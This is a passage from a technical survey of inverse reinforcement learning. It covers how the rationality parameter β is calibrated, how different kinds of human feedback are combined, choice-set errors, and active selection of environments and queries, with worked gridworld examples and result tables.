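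They tested the method in a 10 × 10 gridworld with four colours of tile, each worth a different amount. For each kind of feedback, a simulated person gave five responses under each of four known rewards, and the researchers fitted β to these 20 responses. They then inferred a new reward from five more responses. They scored this inferred reward by how much reward an agent would lose by optimising it, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random behaviour.

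The average error in the fitted β was about 0.05 for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. Inference with the fitted value worked about as well as with the true one, and far better than with the default β = 1 when the feedback was very noisy. When the simulated person was more rational than β = 1 implies, using the default did little harm to the agent's behaviour but made the inferred weights less accurate.

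This asymmetry arises because a choice that falls short of the best option by g has a probability of at most exp(−βg) under the true reward. For g = 1, this limit is 0.37 at β = 1 but only 0.00005 at β = 10. If the observer sets β too high, a single mistake by the person can nearly rule out the true reward. Setting β too low mainly makes the observer less certain. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side.

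They also try to prove that this is safe for people who never make mistakes. According to their Proposition 1, the true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the observer assumes. The proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, and the proposition is false in general. For example, the true weights in the room with the rug, scaled to length 1, are −1/3, −2/3 and 2/3. With β = 1, they give a 73% chance of preferring the long way to the straight path. Weights of −1 for the rug and 0 for everything else give 95%, so they fit that answer better than the true weights do. The case for erring low therefore rests on the simulations and on the limit above.

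When different kinds of feedback are pooled, the advice also has to apply to their β values together. Lowering β for careful comparisons but not for clumsy demonstrations gives the demonstrations more influence, as in the joystick example.

Ghosal and colleagues also tried the method with seven people. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. Slippery controls made demonstrations harder to give than comparisons. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and inferred the fifth. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations and made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting helped most when an algorithm chose which kind of feedback to request.

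The sample is small and all five rewards were assigned, so the study doesn't show whether β stays the same when people pursue their own goals. Someone who cares more about the real task than the exercise would follow the reward more closely on the real task, and the observer would mistake this for stronger preferences or greater care, depending on which quantity the observer holds fixed.

People may also err in ways that random noise doesn't describe. For simulated people who were both short-sighted and overly focused on extreme rewards, fitting β reduced the loss from 0.37 to 0.11, compared with 0.05 for an observer who knew the exact biases. Fitting β didn't reduce the loss for simulated people who were over-optimistic. Their best β varied more between known rewards, so calibrating on several rewards can reveal this kind of problem.

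### Experiments that combine several kinds

Several research groups start with demonstrations and then ask people to compare trajectories. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) cites Bıyık and co-authors (2022) as an example. Under the joint likelihood, the posterior after the demonstrations becomes the prior for the comparisons, and the same feedback in the opposite order would give the same final estimate. The order still matters because early feedback can guide the choice of later questions. Metz and colleagues consider their work closest to that of Mehta and Losey (2022), who train a single reward model on several kinds of feedback within the reward-rational framework.

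Metz and colleagues used more kinds of feedback but combined them in a simpler way. They simulated six kinds: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of how good a type of situation is, and comparisons between two such descriptions. Their ten environments included simulated walking robots, a robot arm and motorway traffic. For each kind, they generated datasets with 10,000 trajectory segments or 10,000 groups of similar situations, and trained a separate neural network to predict reward. They then averaged the six predictions, either equally or with more weight on those with lower uncertainty. Finally, they trained an agent on the result.

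For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the average matched the best single kind of feedback. For Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, it did no better than the typical single kind and sometimes did worse. Preliminary trials suggested that selected combinations work better than all six kinds together. Metz and colleagues suspect that the networks' uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated, which would distort the weights in the average.

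Averaging also works poorly unless the researcher first puts the networks' outputs on a common scale. Noiseless comparisons don't fix the scale of a reward, whereas ratings from 1 to 10 do. Without a common scale, the network with the largest outputs dominates the average, even if its evidence is poor. The joint likelihood avoids this problem because it has a single reward function, fitted to all the feedback.

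The successes are also weaker evidence for mixing feedback types than they seem. The combined model used six sets of feedback and each single-type model used one, so matching the best of them doesn't show that a mixture makes better use of the same amount of data. An agent's performance is also a poor guide to whether its reward function is correct. In the Humanoid environment, agents performed almost as well as the expert even though the learned rewards correlated poorly with the true one. In the Ant environment, the correlation was high, but the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

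In 2026, Larian and colleagues combined demonstrations with one other kind of feedback at a time. They used hard constraints, which assume that the person never errs and so avoid the problem of β. In each of two domains, a small gridworld and a maze with lava, they generated 50 environments that shared a reward but had different layouts, and held out ten for testing. When an algorithm chose the environments and the queries, the learned rewards led to almost no loss in the held-out environments. But demonstrations alone had already achieved this in both domains, so adding a second kind of feedback could improve the results very little. They left noisy human feedback to future work.

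### Options the person never considered

A wrong β gives a piece of feedback too much or too little weight, while a wrong choice set can reverse its meaning. Jeon and colleagues warn that the observer may get an implicit choice set wrong because nobody sees it, an error that Freedman, Shah and Dragan call choice set misspecification.

Suppose a person wants the robot to cross the room but doesn't know about the long way round. They steer it straight across, which is the better of the two paths they know. This choice implies only that 3w_rug ≥ 2w_dirt. An observer who assumes the person considered all four paths also infers that they rejected the long way, which gives w_rug ≥ 0 and rules out the true weight of −1.

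With β = 1 instead of hard constraints, and the other two weights known, each such demonstration multiplies the odds of a rug weight of +1 over −1 by about 23 under the wrong choice set and about 1.4 under the correct one. After three demonstrations, the factors are about 12,000 and 2.5. Under the wrong choice set, more data of the same kind makes the observer more certain of the wrong answer.

Calibration can help reveal a mistaken choice set. Suppose the observer knows the true weights and fits β to these demonstrations, again assuming four options. The straight path is worth −1, while a random choice among the four would average −0.25. The person therefore seems to do worse than chance, and the best-fitting β is 0. An observer who uses this value will ignore the demonstrations, which wastes evidence but does less harm than trusting them. A β near zero for someone who is plainly trying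 is a reason to check the choice set.

For hard constraints, it is safer to assume too few options than too many. Omitting an option the person considered only loses an inequality, while adding one they didn't consider can create a false inequality.

This assumption also affects results in practice. Metz and colleagues model each demonstration as preferred to a trajectory of random behaviour, and report that this worked better than comparing the demonstration with other imperfect trajectories.

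### When the feedback conflicts

Errors become easier to see when different kinds of feedback contradict each other. The person switched the robot off one step late, which gave 4w_rug ≥ w_goal, while the demonstration of the long way gave w_rug ≤ 0 and w_goal ≥ 0. Together, these inequalities force both weights to be zero. This excludes the true reward and leaves only rewards in which the rug and the goal don't matter.

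Setting all the weights to zero satisfies every inequality of this form, so a computer program that looks for any solution will find one even when the feedback conflicts. One way to exclude this solution is to require the chosen option to be better by some small margin. The late stop and the demonstration then have no common solution, and the observer knows that at least one assumption is wrong.

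A joint likelihood doesn't fail this way, because it treats the late stop as an unlikely mistake. But that mistake can still shift the estimate a lot. With β = 1, the stop has a probability of 0.25% under the true weights, but 88% if the rug were worth +1. This one press therefore multiplies the odds of +1 over −1 by about 360. Two comparisons in which the person prefers the long way to the straight path are needed to cancel it out. With β = 0.1 for stops, the factor falls to about 1.5.

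The observer can look for such conflicts by calculating how probable each piece of feedback is under the pooled estimate. A few improbable choices that favour different changes to the reward suggest ordinary slips or a β that is too high. If the improbable choices all come from one kind of feedback and favour the same change, the grounding or the choice set is more likely to be wrong. This check works only if there is enough other feedback to keep the faulty kind from determining the estimate. It also can't detect a mistake that affects every kind in the same way, such as the false belief about the antique rug.

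### Which kind of feedback the person chose

When people can choose how to give feedback, their choice of method, which Jeon and colleagues call the *meta-choice*, is also evidence. Suppose the robot sets off straight across the rug, and the person can either push it onto another path or switch it off. If they push it onto the long way round, the correction alone doesn't constrain w_goal. But they could have switched the robot off before it reached the rug, so their choice to correct it instead suggests that they want it to reach the goal. If they had switched it off, the observer could have inferred that reaching the goal wasn't worth even the long way round.

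To include this evidence, the observer multiplies the probability of each piece of feedback by the probability that the person would choose that kind:

P(kind i|r) = exp(β₀ Rᵢ(r)) / Σ exp(β₀ Rⱼ(r))

Rᵢ(r) is the expected reward of the trajectory that results when a person with reward function r uses feedback of kind i, allowing for any mistakes they make in using it. The sum runs over the available kinds of feedback, and β₀ measures how carefully the person chooses among them.

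Suppose the person in the example never errs within either kind of feedback. If the goal is worth 2, a push leads to a reward of 2 and the off switch to 0, so with β₀ = 1 the person pushes 88% of the time. If the goal is worth −2, they push only 12% of the time. The decision to push rather than use the off switch therefore makes 2 about seven times as likely as −2, although the push itself doesn't distinguish between them.

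Jeon and colleagues simulated this choice in a gridworld with lava. Switching the agent off was best in one layout, where every correction led through lava, and correcting it was best in the other. In both layouts, an observer who took the meta-choice into account learned more from the same feedback than one who ignored it. The agent also lost less reward in new environments, and the advantage grew with β₀.

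Jeon and colleagues then tested what happens when the observer gets β₀ wrong, averaging over 50 random rewards. If the simulated person chose carefully, with a β₀ of 2.5 or more, errors in the observer's assumed β₀ changed the inferred beliefs very little. If the person chose at random, an observer who assumed a careful choice drew badly wrong conclusions. They therefore advise ignoring the meta-choice for people who seem poor at choosing between kinds of feedback.

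A real person may also press the off switch because it is within reach, or because the arm is too heavy to push. Jeon and colleagues suggest adding the person's effort to the model. Otherwise, the observer would mistake a preference for the easier method for one about where the robot should go. The meta-choice also applies only to feedback people give on purpose. An untrodden rug is evidence about the reward, but the people who walked around it weren't choosing between that and pressing a button.

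## Choosing environments and questions under a budget

Demonstrations and answers take up people's time, so an observer can usually collect only a few. The rank test shows whether a given set of environments is enough, but not which environment to try next when the budget is too small for a full set. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments one at a time, a setup they believed was new. They assume a perfect expert whose reward depends only on the state.

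### Searching with full control of the dynamics

Amin and Singh aim to recover the reward up to scale and an added constant, which is the most anyone can learn from a perfect expert. They rescale every reward so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, and they require nothing of the algorithm when the true reward is constant.

Suppose the observer can set any transition probabilities on d states. The algorithm needs only two actions:

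1. Pair up the states. In each state, one action stays and the other moves to the partner. The agent settles in whichever state of the pair it prefers, so one experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. Repeat with the winners until one state is left.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. Make it impossible to leave the best and worst states. In every other state s, let one action stay in s and the other lead to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. The gamble is worth 1 − α, so if the agent takes it, R(s) ≤ 1 − α, and if the agent stays, R(s) ≥ 1 − α.
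4. Adjust α for each state to halve the range of possible values, and repeat until every range is narrow enough.

If the commuter's three outcomes are the states, with a jam worth 0, the train 1 and a clear drive 3, then the train is worth 1/3 after rescaling. She accepts a gamble worth 1/2, refuses one worth 1/4 and accepts one worth 3/8. From these three experiments, the observer knows that the train is worth between 1/4 and 3/8.

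Each experiment tests all the states at once, so the number of experiments needed for d states grows only as log(d/ε), where ε is the largest acceptable error. With 100 states and ε = 0.01, the observer needs 20 experiments: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and six to measure the rest. With 10,000 states and the same ε, 34 are enough.

This result assumes that the experimenter can set any dynamics, including those of variables such as the weather, so no exogenous variables remain to hide part of the reward. The search also requires an expert who never makes a mistake, because one wrong choice discards the half of the range that contains the true value. A soft-optimal agent is most likely to make that mistake in the last gambles, which are worth almost the same as staying, because it errs most often when the options are close in value. If the observer knows a soft-optimal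 policy exactly, however, two environments can be enough, without any search.

### Greedy selection from a fixed menu

More realistically, the observer can choose only from a fixed set of environments. Amin and Singh measure progress by the volume of rewards that the experiments have ruled out. The observer can't know in advance how the agent will behave in a new environment, so their algorithm scores each environment by the smallest volume it could rule out, given the rewards that could still be the true one. The observer then watches the agent in the highest-scoring environment and repeats the process.

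Each experiment rules out a certain set of rewards, so it removes fewer if earlier experiments have already ruled out some of them. Because of these diminishing returns, two environments can't be useless separately but informative together, which could make a greedy method like this go wrong.

Let OPT be the largest volume that any strategy can guarantee to rule out with n experiments, and suppose the greedy algorithm is still short of it by some gap. Adding n suitable experiments would close the gap. Because of diminishing returns, their separate contributions add up to at least the whole gap, so at least one of them closes 1/n of it. The greedy choice does at least as well, which leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/n of the gap. After B choices, the gap is at most OPT × e^(−B/n). It is therefore no more than ε after

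B = n ln(OPT/ε)

experiments. If five ideal experiments would rule out some volume, about 23 greedy ones are guaranteed to rule out 99% of it.

Amin and Singh tested the greedy algorithm on a simulated agent in a 10 × 10 maze, where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Calculating the volumes exactly is impractical, so in each round the algorithm compared ten random mazes using 1,000 reward functions sampled from the feasible set. After 25 rounds, the largest error in any cell's reward averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy algorithm reached 0.97 after 16 rounds. With a single maze, the lowest error was above 5.

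### Learning only from mistakes

Often the observer can't choose the environments. A household robot, for example, has to do whatever tasks come up. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) split the reward for each task into a known part, such as a payment for parking the car, and an unknown part that stays the same across tasks, such as courtesy to other drivers. The robot proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's expected reward is more than ε below the best possible, the proposal counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the best policy.

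Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) of possible weights that always contains the true ones, and the robot acts as if the centre were correct. When the robot makes a mistake, the demonstrated policy is better than the robot's under the true weights but no better under the centre. Subtracting the second comparison from the first gives an inequality that the true weights satisfy and the centre doesn't. The algorithm cuts the ellipsoid in half through the centre, keeps the half containing the true weights and encloses it in a new, smaller ellipsoid.

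With d unknown weights, each cut reduces the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))). No cut removes weights within ε/2 of the true ones, so the volume can't shrink forever. It follows that the robot makes at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes, however many tasks it faces and even if an adversary picks them. For three weights and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 100. Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case any algorithm makes a number of mistakes that grows at least as fast as d log(1/ε), so some dependence on d is unavoidable. If the person shows single trajectories instead of complete policies, the robot has to average over batches of mistakes before each cut, and the bound grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

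A robot can make few mistakes without learning the reward. If every task is the same, it can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, even though most of the feasible set remains. The person also has to judge every proposal, including the good ones, and can stop only when no possible task would lead to a mistake. Amin and colleagues prove that the centre is then within ε of the true weights.

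If the robot can choose the tasks, it can learn the reward function much faster. Amin and colleagues use one environment in which the person can either stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth 0. The robot varies a known bonus for staying until the person switches, doing this for every state at once. If each state's unknown reward lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states. Because the bonus is in known units, this method also reveals the scale of the rewards, which Amin and Singh's gambles could not.

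### Choosing the environment with the most at stake

Reducing the volume of the feasible set can waste effort on parts of the reward that never affect a decision. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by regret instead. The regret of a policy π in an environment with dynamics T, if the reward is R, is the best achievable value minus the value of π. Given the observer's current beliefs about R, they pick the environment that solves

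max over T of min over π of E[V*(R,T) − V(π,R,T)].

The inner minimum finds the best compromise policy, which is the optimal policy for the average reward. The outer maximum finds the environment where even this compromise is expected to lose the most.

Suppose the observer of the room with the rug knows the weights for dirt and the goal but thinks the rug weight is equally likely to be −1 or +1. In the original room, the long way is worth 2 in either case, and the straight path is worth −1 or 5. Either route loses 3 half the time, so the regret is 1.5. In a second room with no long way round, the best compromise is to go straight across. This loses 1 compared with waiting if the rug is bad and nothing if it is good, so the regret is 0.5. The rule therefore chooses the original room. A perfect expert's choice would reveal the sign of the rug weight in either room, so the rule's choice depends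 on how much reward could be lost, not on how much the observer would learn.

If the regret in an environment is above zero, no policy is optimal there for every reward the observer considers possible, so the observer can rule out at least one of these rewards by seeing the policy a perfect expert follows in it. If the regret is zero in every available environment, optimizing the average of the possible rewards gives optimal behaviour in all of them, so the observer can stop even if many rewards remain.

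Kleine Buening and colleagues first tried this in a simulated maze with three goals and patches of lava, where the learner could move obstacles. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the others. With the regret rule, the learner blocked the way to goals it already knew in each new maze. After three mazes with two demonstrations each, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. Random mazes did not reveal all the goals, partly because some left the expert no route to any goal. The regret rule avoids such mazes because every policy does equally badly in them.

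For larger problems, the researchers replaced the full set of beliefs with one estimated reward per environment. They gave each method 50 demonstrations, then trained new policies on the learned reward in ten unseen environments with different walls, gravity or body shapes. Scores in the table run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for matching the expert.

| Task | One environment | Random environments | Chosen by regret |
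|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 52 ± 7 | 53 ± 12 | 71 ± 2 |
| Hopper | 34 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 52 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 16 ± 7 | 40 ± 11 | 35 ± 13 |
| Swimmer | 44 ± 8 | 53 ± 5 | 69 ± 12 |

The ranges are standard errors. Choosing environments by regret beat using a single environment in all four tasks, but it beat random choice only in the maze and Swimmer. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, the improvement comes just from using varied environments. Choosing by regret also takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies to train grows with the square of the number of rounds. In Swimmer, copying the expert's actions scored 130, so learning a reward isn't always the best way to cope with new conditions.

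### When one environment can't be enough

The methods so far choose environments for demonstrations. Larian and colleagues choose both the environments and the feedback to give in each one, and prove a theorem about when a second environment is necessary.

The reward is again a weighted sum of d known features. An environment's feature differences are the differences in feature counts between every pair of its possible trajectories, and their span is the set of all vectors that can be built by scaling and adding them. Larian and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if a second environment has feature differences outside the span of the first environment's, then some wrong weights fit all the feedback the first environment could ever provide but conflict with feedback from the second.

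To prove this, take a feature difference from the second environment that lies outside the first one's span, and let u be its component perpendicular to that span. Adding any multiple of u to the true weights leaves every comparison in the first environment unchanged, but a large enough multiple with the right sign reverses a comparison in the second.

For example, suppose there is no dirt in the first room, and the robot can only go straight across, take the long way or wait. These options differ only in the rug and goal features, so a dirt weight of −2 and one of +100 fit all possible feedback from this room equally well. In the original room, which has a dirty path, a weight of +100 would send the robot through the dirt.

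Amin and colleagues noticed that the same obstacle arises when the environment is fixed and only the known part of the reward varies. If a combination of features has the same expected total under every policy, as the weather does, no choice of task reveals its weight.

A second environment can also help when it has the same span as the first. Suppose the straight path crosses three steps of rug in one room and only one in another, neither room has dirt, and the person's comparisons are perfect. In the first room, the person prefers waiting to crossing, so the goal is worth at most three times the penalty for a step on the rug. In the second, the person prefers crossing, so the goal is worth at least as much as the penalty. Together, the two rooms limit the ratio of goal to penalty to between one and three, even though their spans are the same. If the comparisons are noisy and the observer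 knows their exact frequencies, the second room adds nothing, because the log-odds already give the exact difference in reward for every pair. The observer can then calculate all the weights as soon as the spans of the environments together cover all d dimensions.

### Covering the constraints in two stages

Larian and colleagues call their algorithm Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching, or HSCOT. It first lists every distinct inequality that any available piece of feedback would give in any training environment. In the first stage, it repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most uncovered inequalities, until the chosen environments cover the whole list. In the second stage, it picks individual pieces of feedback from those environments in the same way.

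Both stages have diminishing returns, so the earlier argument for greedy selection applies to each. If five environments could cover a list of 1,000 inequalities, greedy selection in the first stage would cover it with at most 35 environments.

The list can be longer than necessary, because the algorithm removes duplicates but not inequalities that follow from others. In the room with the rug, comparing all pairs of the four paths gives six distinct inequalities. The three that compare paths next to each other in the ranking imply the other three, but HSCOT would keep all six on the list. Amin and Singh's volume measure doesn't have this problem, since an implied inequality removes no volume.

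Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT in a 6 × 6 gridworld and a lava maze, holding out ten of the 50 environments in each domain. They repeated the whole procedure with ten random seeds. The baseline picked the same number of pieces of feedback uniformly at random.

HSCOT covered every inequality on the list, while random selection covered only a small fraction. In the held-out environments, policies trained on HSCOT's rewards had no loss in the gridworld and almost none in the lava maze, whichever kind of feedback it used. Random selection led to clear losses in both. Stops were the weakest kind of feedback, with an average loss of 0.188 across all 50 lava mazes when HSCOT chose them, compared with zero for each of the other three kinds.

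HSCOT also used fewer environments than random selection, averaging 4.9 versus 6.2 for demonstrations and 8.9 versus 11.0 for stops across the two domains. Larian and colleagues conclude that choosing environments well is critical. But the baseline chose both the environments and the feedback at random, so the experiment doesn't show how much each stage contributes. The numbers of environments are fairly close, so the choice of feedback could explain much of the difference.

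Random selection also changed how useful each kind of feedback was. In the lava maze, random stops worked better than random comparisons. Avoiding lava matters most there, and people stop the robot just before it enters lava, whereas two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch.

HSCOT's largest limitation is that it assumes a teacher who already knows the true reward. The algorithm needs the optimal trajectories to list the inequalities that demonstrations would give. It therefore shows how little feedback a well-informed teacher would need, not how a robot should decide what to ask. Comparisons are an exception because the two trajectories determine the plane that the answer will cut along, and the reward determines only which side of the plane is kept. An observer who doesn't know the reward could select the same comparisons.

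The experiments are also easy because the features are given, the worlds are small and deterministic, and the feedback contains no errors. Uniform sampling is a weak baseline. Comparing HSCOT with Amin and Singh's greedy algorithm or the regret rule would better show whether its two stages are worthwhile.

### Asking the most informative question

A robot that doesn't know the reward can choose the question whose answer it expects to be most informative. An early rule of this kind, volume removal, favours questions for which the robot considers each answer equally likely, since an answer it can already predict would teach it little. But *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) shows that, under this rule, one of the best possible questions is to show the person two identical trajectories, even though their answer would reveal nothing about the reward.

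The person's answer is then random, so the robot learns nothing from it. Volume removal works in practice only because computers usually fail to find this solution.

Information gain, also called mutual information, corrects the rule by subtracting the uncertainty that comes from the person:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | r)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, here in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the robot knew the reward, averaged over the rewards it considers possible.

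Suppose again that the rug weight is equally likely to be −1 or +1, and that β = 1. The robot can ask the person to compare two paths that differ only in how many steps they spend on the rug:

| Difference in steps on the rug | Chance of each answer | Chance that the answer matches the person's true preference | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 0.16 |
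| 3 | 50% | 95% | 0.72 |

Volume removal gives all three questions the same score. Information gain gives the highest score to the last one, which is also the easiest to answer. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for choosing such questions, credits Biyik and co-authors with proposing the information gain rule and showing that its questions are both informative and easy.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compares the two rules, volume removal and information gain, with simulated users and with real people. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule. The tasks included driving and controlling a physical robot arm. Information gain led to faster learning in every case. Letting people answer that two options were about equal helped volume removal a lot, but information gain was still faster. *Learning Preferences for Interactive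 Autonomy* (2022) explains that volume removal was slower because it often produced trajectories that people could hardly tell apart.

Unlike HSCOT, this method doesn't need a teacher who knows the reward, because the robot averages over all the rewards and answers it considers possible. But it needs a prior and a value for β. If β is 0.1 instead of 1, the gain from the best question in the table falls from 0.72 bits to 0.016 bits, so a robot with the wrong β may use its budget on the wrong questions.

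Information gain also has diminishing returns if the answers are conditionally independent given the reward. Earlier answers can only reduce the robot's average uncertainty about the next one, while the uncertainty that comes from the person stays the same. The guarantee for greedy selection therefore extends to a list of questions that the robot fixes in advance.

The robot can use the same calculation for other kinds of feedback by replacing the answer with a demonstration or a correction. It can also use the calculation to choose the environment in which to request feedback. Jeon and colleagues suggest using their choice model to decide between kinds of feedback. If one kind takes more of the person's time, the robot can divide each kind's gain by the time it takes.

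But information gain, like volume, counts knowledge that may never affect a decision. If the robot is unsure whether a step in dirt is worth −2 or −3, a comparison between the dirty path and waiting is informative. In the room with the rug, however, the long way is best for both values, so the regret is zero and a robot using the regret rule would not ask the question. *APReL* includes a version of regret for comparisons, by Wilde, Kulić and Smith, for robots that only need to find the best behaviour.

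## Judging whether the remaining ambiguity matters

When the budget runs out, several rewards usually still fit the data, and the observer has to decide whether to act or to collect more. The decision depends on what the reward will be used for. Lazzati and Metelli describe each use by a set of possible outputs, which can be policies, numbers or rewards, and a function L(r,x), which gives the loss from choosing output x if r is the true reward.

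Suppose the observer of the room with the rug knows that a step in dirt is worth −2 and the goal is worth 2, and has narrowed the rug weight to −1, −0.5 or 0. In a second room, the robot's only options are to cross three steps of rug to the goal or to wait, and waiting is worth 0.

| Rug weight | Value of crossing | Loss from crossing | Loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
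| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the robot only has to imitate the person in the original room, it can copy the long way round and lose nothing under any candidate. If it has to plan in the second room, the best policy depends on which candidate is true. If the observer wants to know how much better crossing is than waiting, the answer is different under each of the three candidates. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, only the first use tolerates the ambiguity.

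### When two environments settle behaviour in a third

For planning, an observer who knows the dynamics can check this before collecting any data. Suppose the observer will learn a soft-optimal agent's exact policy in two environments and wants to plan in a third. Rolland and colleagues say that the first two *generalize* to the third if every reward that fits both policies leads to optimal behaviour there. Their Theorem 11 states that this happens if and only if

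rank₁₂ = rank₁₂₃ − n,

where rank₁₂ is the rank of the matrix for the first two environments, rank₁₂₃ is the rank of the matrix for all three, and n is the number of states.

For each matrix, the number of columns (2n for the first, 3n for the second) minus the rank is the number of free directions. The equation therefore holds exactly when watching the agent in the third environment would not narrow down the reward any further. In that case, every remaining change to the reward is also potential shaping in the third environment, so it has no effect on behaviour there. If the equation fails, some reward fits both policies but gives a worse policy in the third environment.

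Two environments that identify the reward up to a constant always pass. A single environment passes only if its shaping terms exactly match those of the new one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite their own earlier proof that a reward transfers exactly to *all* small changes in the dynamics only if it is identified up to a constant. Theorem 11 therefore helps when the new environment differs from the observed ones in limited ways.

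One such difference is a new discount factor. By Corollary 12, any two different discount factors between 0 and 1 generalize to any third if one action's transition matrix commutes with those of all the other actions, meaning that taking that action and then another leads to the same distribution over states as taking them in the opposite order. When this holds, the only ambiguity left after two discount factors is a reward for something whose expected future is the same whatever the agent does, like the farmer's sunshine, and such a reward can't affect choices at any discount factor.

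Without this condition, the prediction can fail. In the three-state environment from the section on the rank test, two discount factors give a rank of 4 and three give 8. Theorem 11 requires 7, so two discount factors don't settle the agent's behaviour at a third. But the condition isn't necessary. In Rolland and colleagues' gridworld, two discount factors were enough to predict behaviour at a third, even though moves on a grid don't always commute at the edges, where the agent stays put.

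In the windy gridworld, the recovered reward produced the right policy under new winds, even though no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. Theorem 11 also explains this result, because with four experts its condition holds for unseen wind distributions in the gridworld's 400 states (100 cells times four wind directions).

The structure of the problem supports the researchers' conjecture that the number four comes from the number of wind directions. The environments differ only in how likely each direction is at the next step. Any distribution over four directions is a weighted combination of four sufficiently different ones, if the weights can be negative, so a fifth expert adds no further information. Two kinds of change to the reward stay hidden. One is a preference for certain winds, and the other is shaping by position, which stays hidden because a given move in a given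 wind ends in the same cell in all these environments. Shaping by position would matter if the robot moved to a grid with a slippery floor, where the same move in the same wind could end in a different cell.

The investment model behaves similarly: firms observed under productivity shocks of 0.02 and 0.04 reveal enough to predict their behaviour under shocks of 0.6.

### When the environments are only nearly enough

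Theorem 11 assumes exact policies. With a finite number of demonstrations, the experts will only be close to optimal under the inferred reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each of them, the policy that is optimal for it loses at most ε under the true reward. Suppose two soft-optimal experts are each within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward. The reward is then ε-transferable to every possible environment, with

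ε = ε̂ / (c sin²(θ/2)).

Here θ is the second principal angle between the two environments' shaping spaces, and c depends on the problem size, the discount factor and the noise. The first principal angle is always zero because both spaces contain the constants. θ is above zero exactly when the pair of environments passes the rank test. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

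Each expert confines the inferred reward to a thin band around the rewards that fit that expert perfectly. Two bands that cross at a wide angle overlap only near the true reward, but if they are almost parallel, the overlap extends far from it, as in the earlier example where a reversed reward fitted almost as well as the true one.

The constant is so large that the bound is hard to use numerically. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, β = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the published formula gives an ε more than 10¹⁶ times ε̂, even at the widest possible angle. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that these factors are large and reflect the worst case. The factor grows exponentially with β/(1 − γ), so the guarantee is weakest for experts who rarely make mistakes.

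The angle between the two training environments is more useful. In a simulation, the researchers inferred a reward from two experts on a grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, using between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. They then used that reward to plan for a south wind, and for a windless grid where each action had the effect of a different one. Stronger winds widened the angle, and transfer to both new environments improved.

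With a single expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the loss in a new environment by the larger of two terms. The first shrinks as the reward fits the expert better. The second depends on the *largest* principal angle between the observed environment and the new one, and more data does not reduce it. It therefore helps if the training environments differ from one another and at least one resembles the environment where the robot will work.

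*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar result for rewards built from known features and learned in any number of environments. Its bound for a new environment is the sum of a term that shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations and a bias from directions of the reward that none of the training environments reveals. The experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and each method received 100 demonstrations. The table shows each method's worst loss in 1,000 unseen environments.

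| Method | Training environments about equally different | Training environments unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copying the expert's actions from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| Reward from ten environments, chosen actively | 0.029 | 0.126 |

With a single training environment, inferring a reward worked slightly worse than copying the expert. The observer had to see the expert in several environments before the inferred reward transferred better than copied behaviour. Better transfer is the usual argument for inferring a reward.

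### Choosing for the worst case

When some of the remaining rewards would lead to bad behaviour, the observer still has to choose an output. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods take an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. In the second room, this could mean picking a rug weight of −1. The robot would then wait, and lose 2 if the person doesn't mind the rug at all. They propose choosing the output whose worst loss over the feasible set is smallest:

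x* = argmin over x of max over r of L(r,x).

They call the loss that remains the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for that use. In the example:

| Use | Best worst-case output | Uninformativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the person in the original room | The long way round | 0 |
| Choosing whether to cross or wait in the second room | Cross | 1 |
| Estimating how much better crossing is than waiting | 0.5 | 1.5 |
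| Estimating the rug weight | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If the robot can randomise, it does better in the second room by crossing with probability 2/3. Its expected loss is then 2/3 if the rug weight is −1 or 0, and less in between. But this is an average over many runs, and a person who minds the rug still loses 1 each time the robot crosses.

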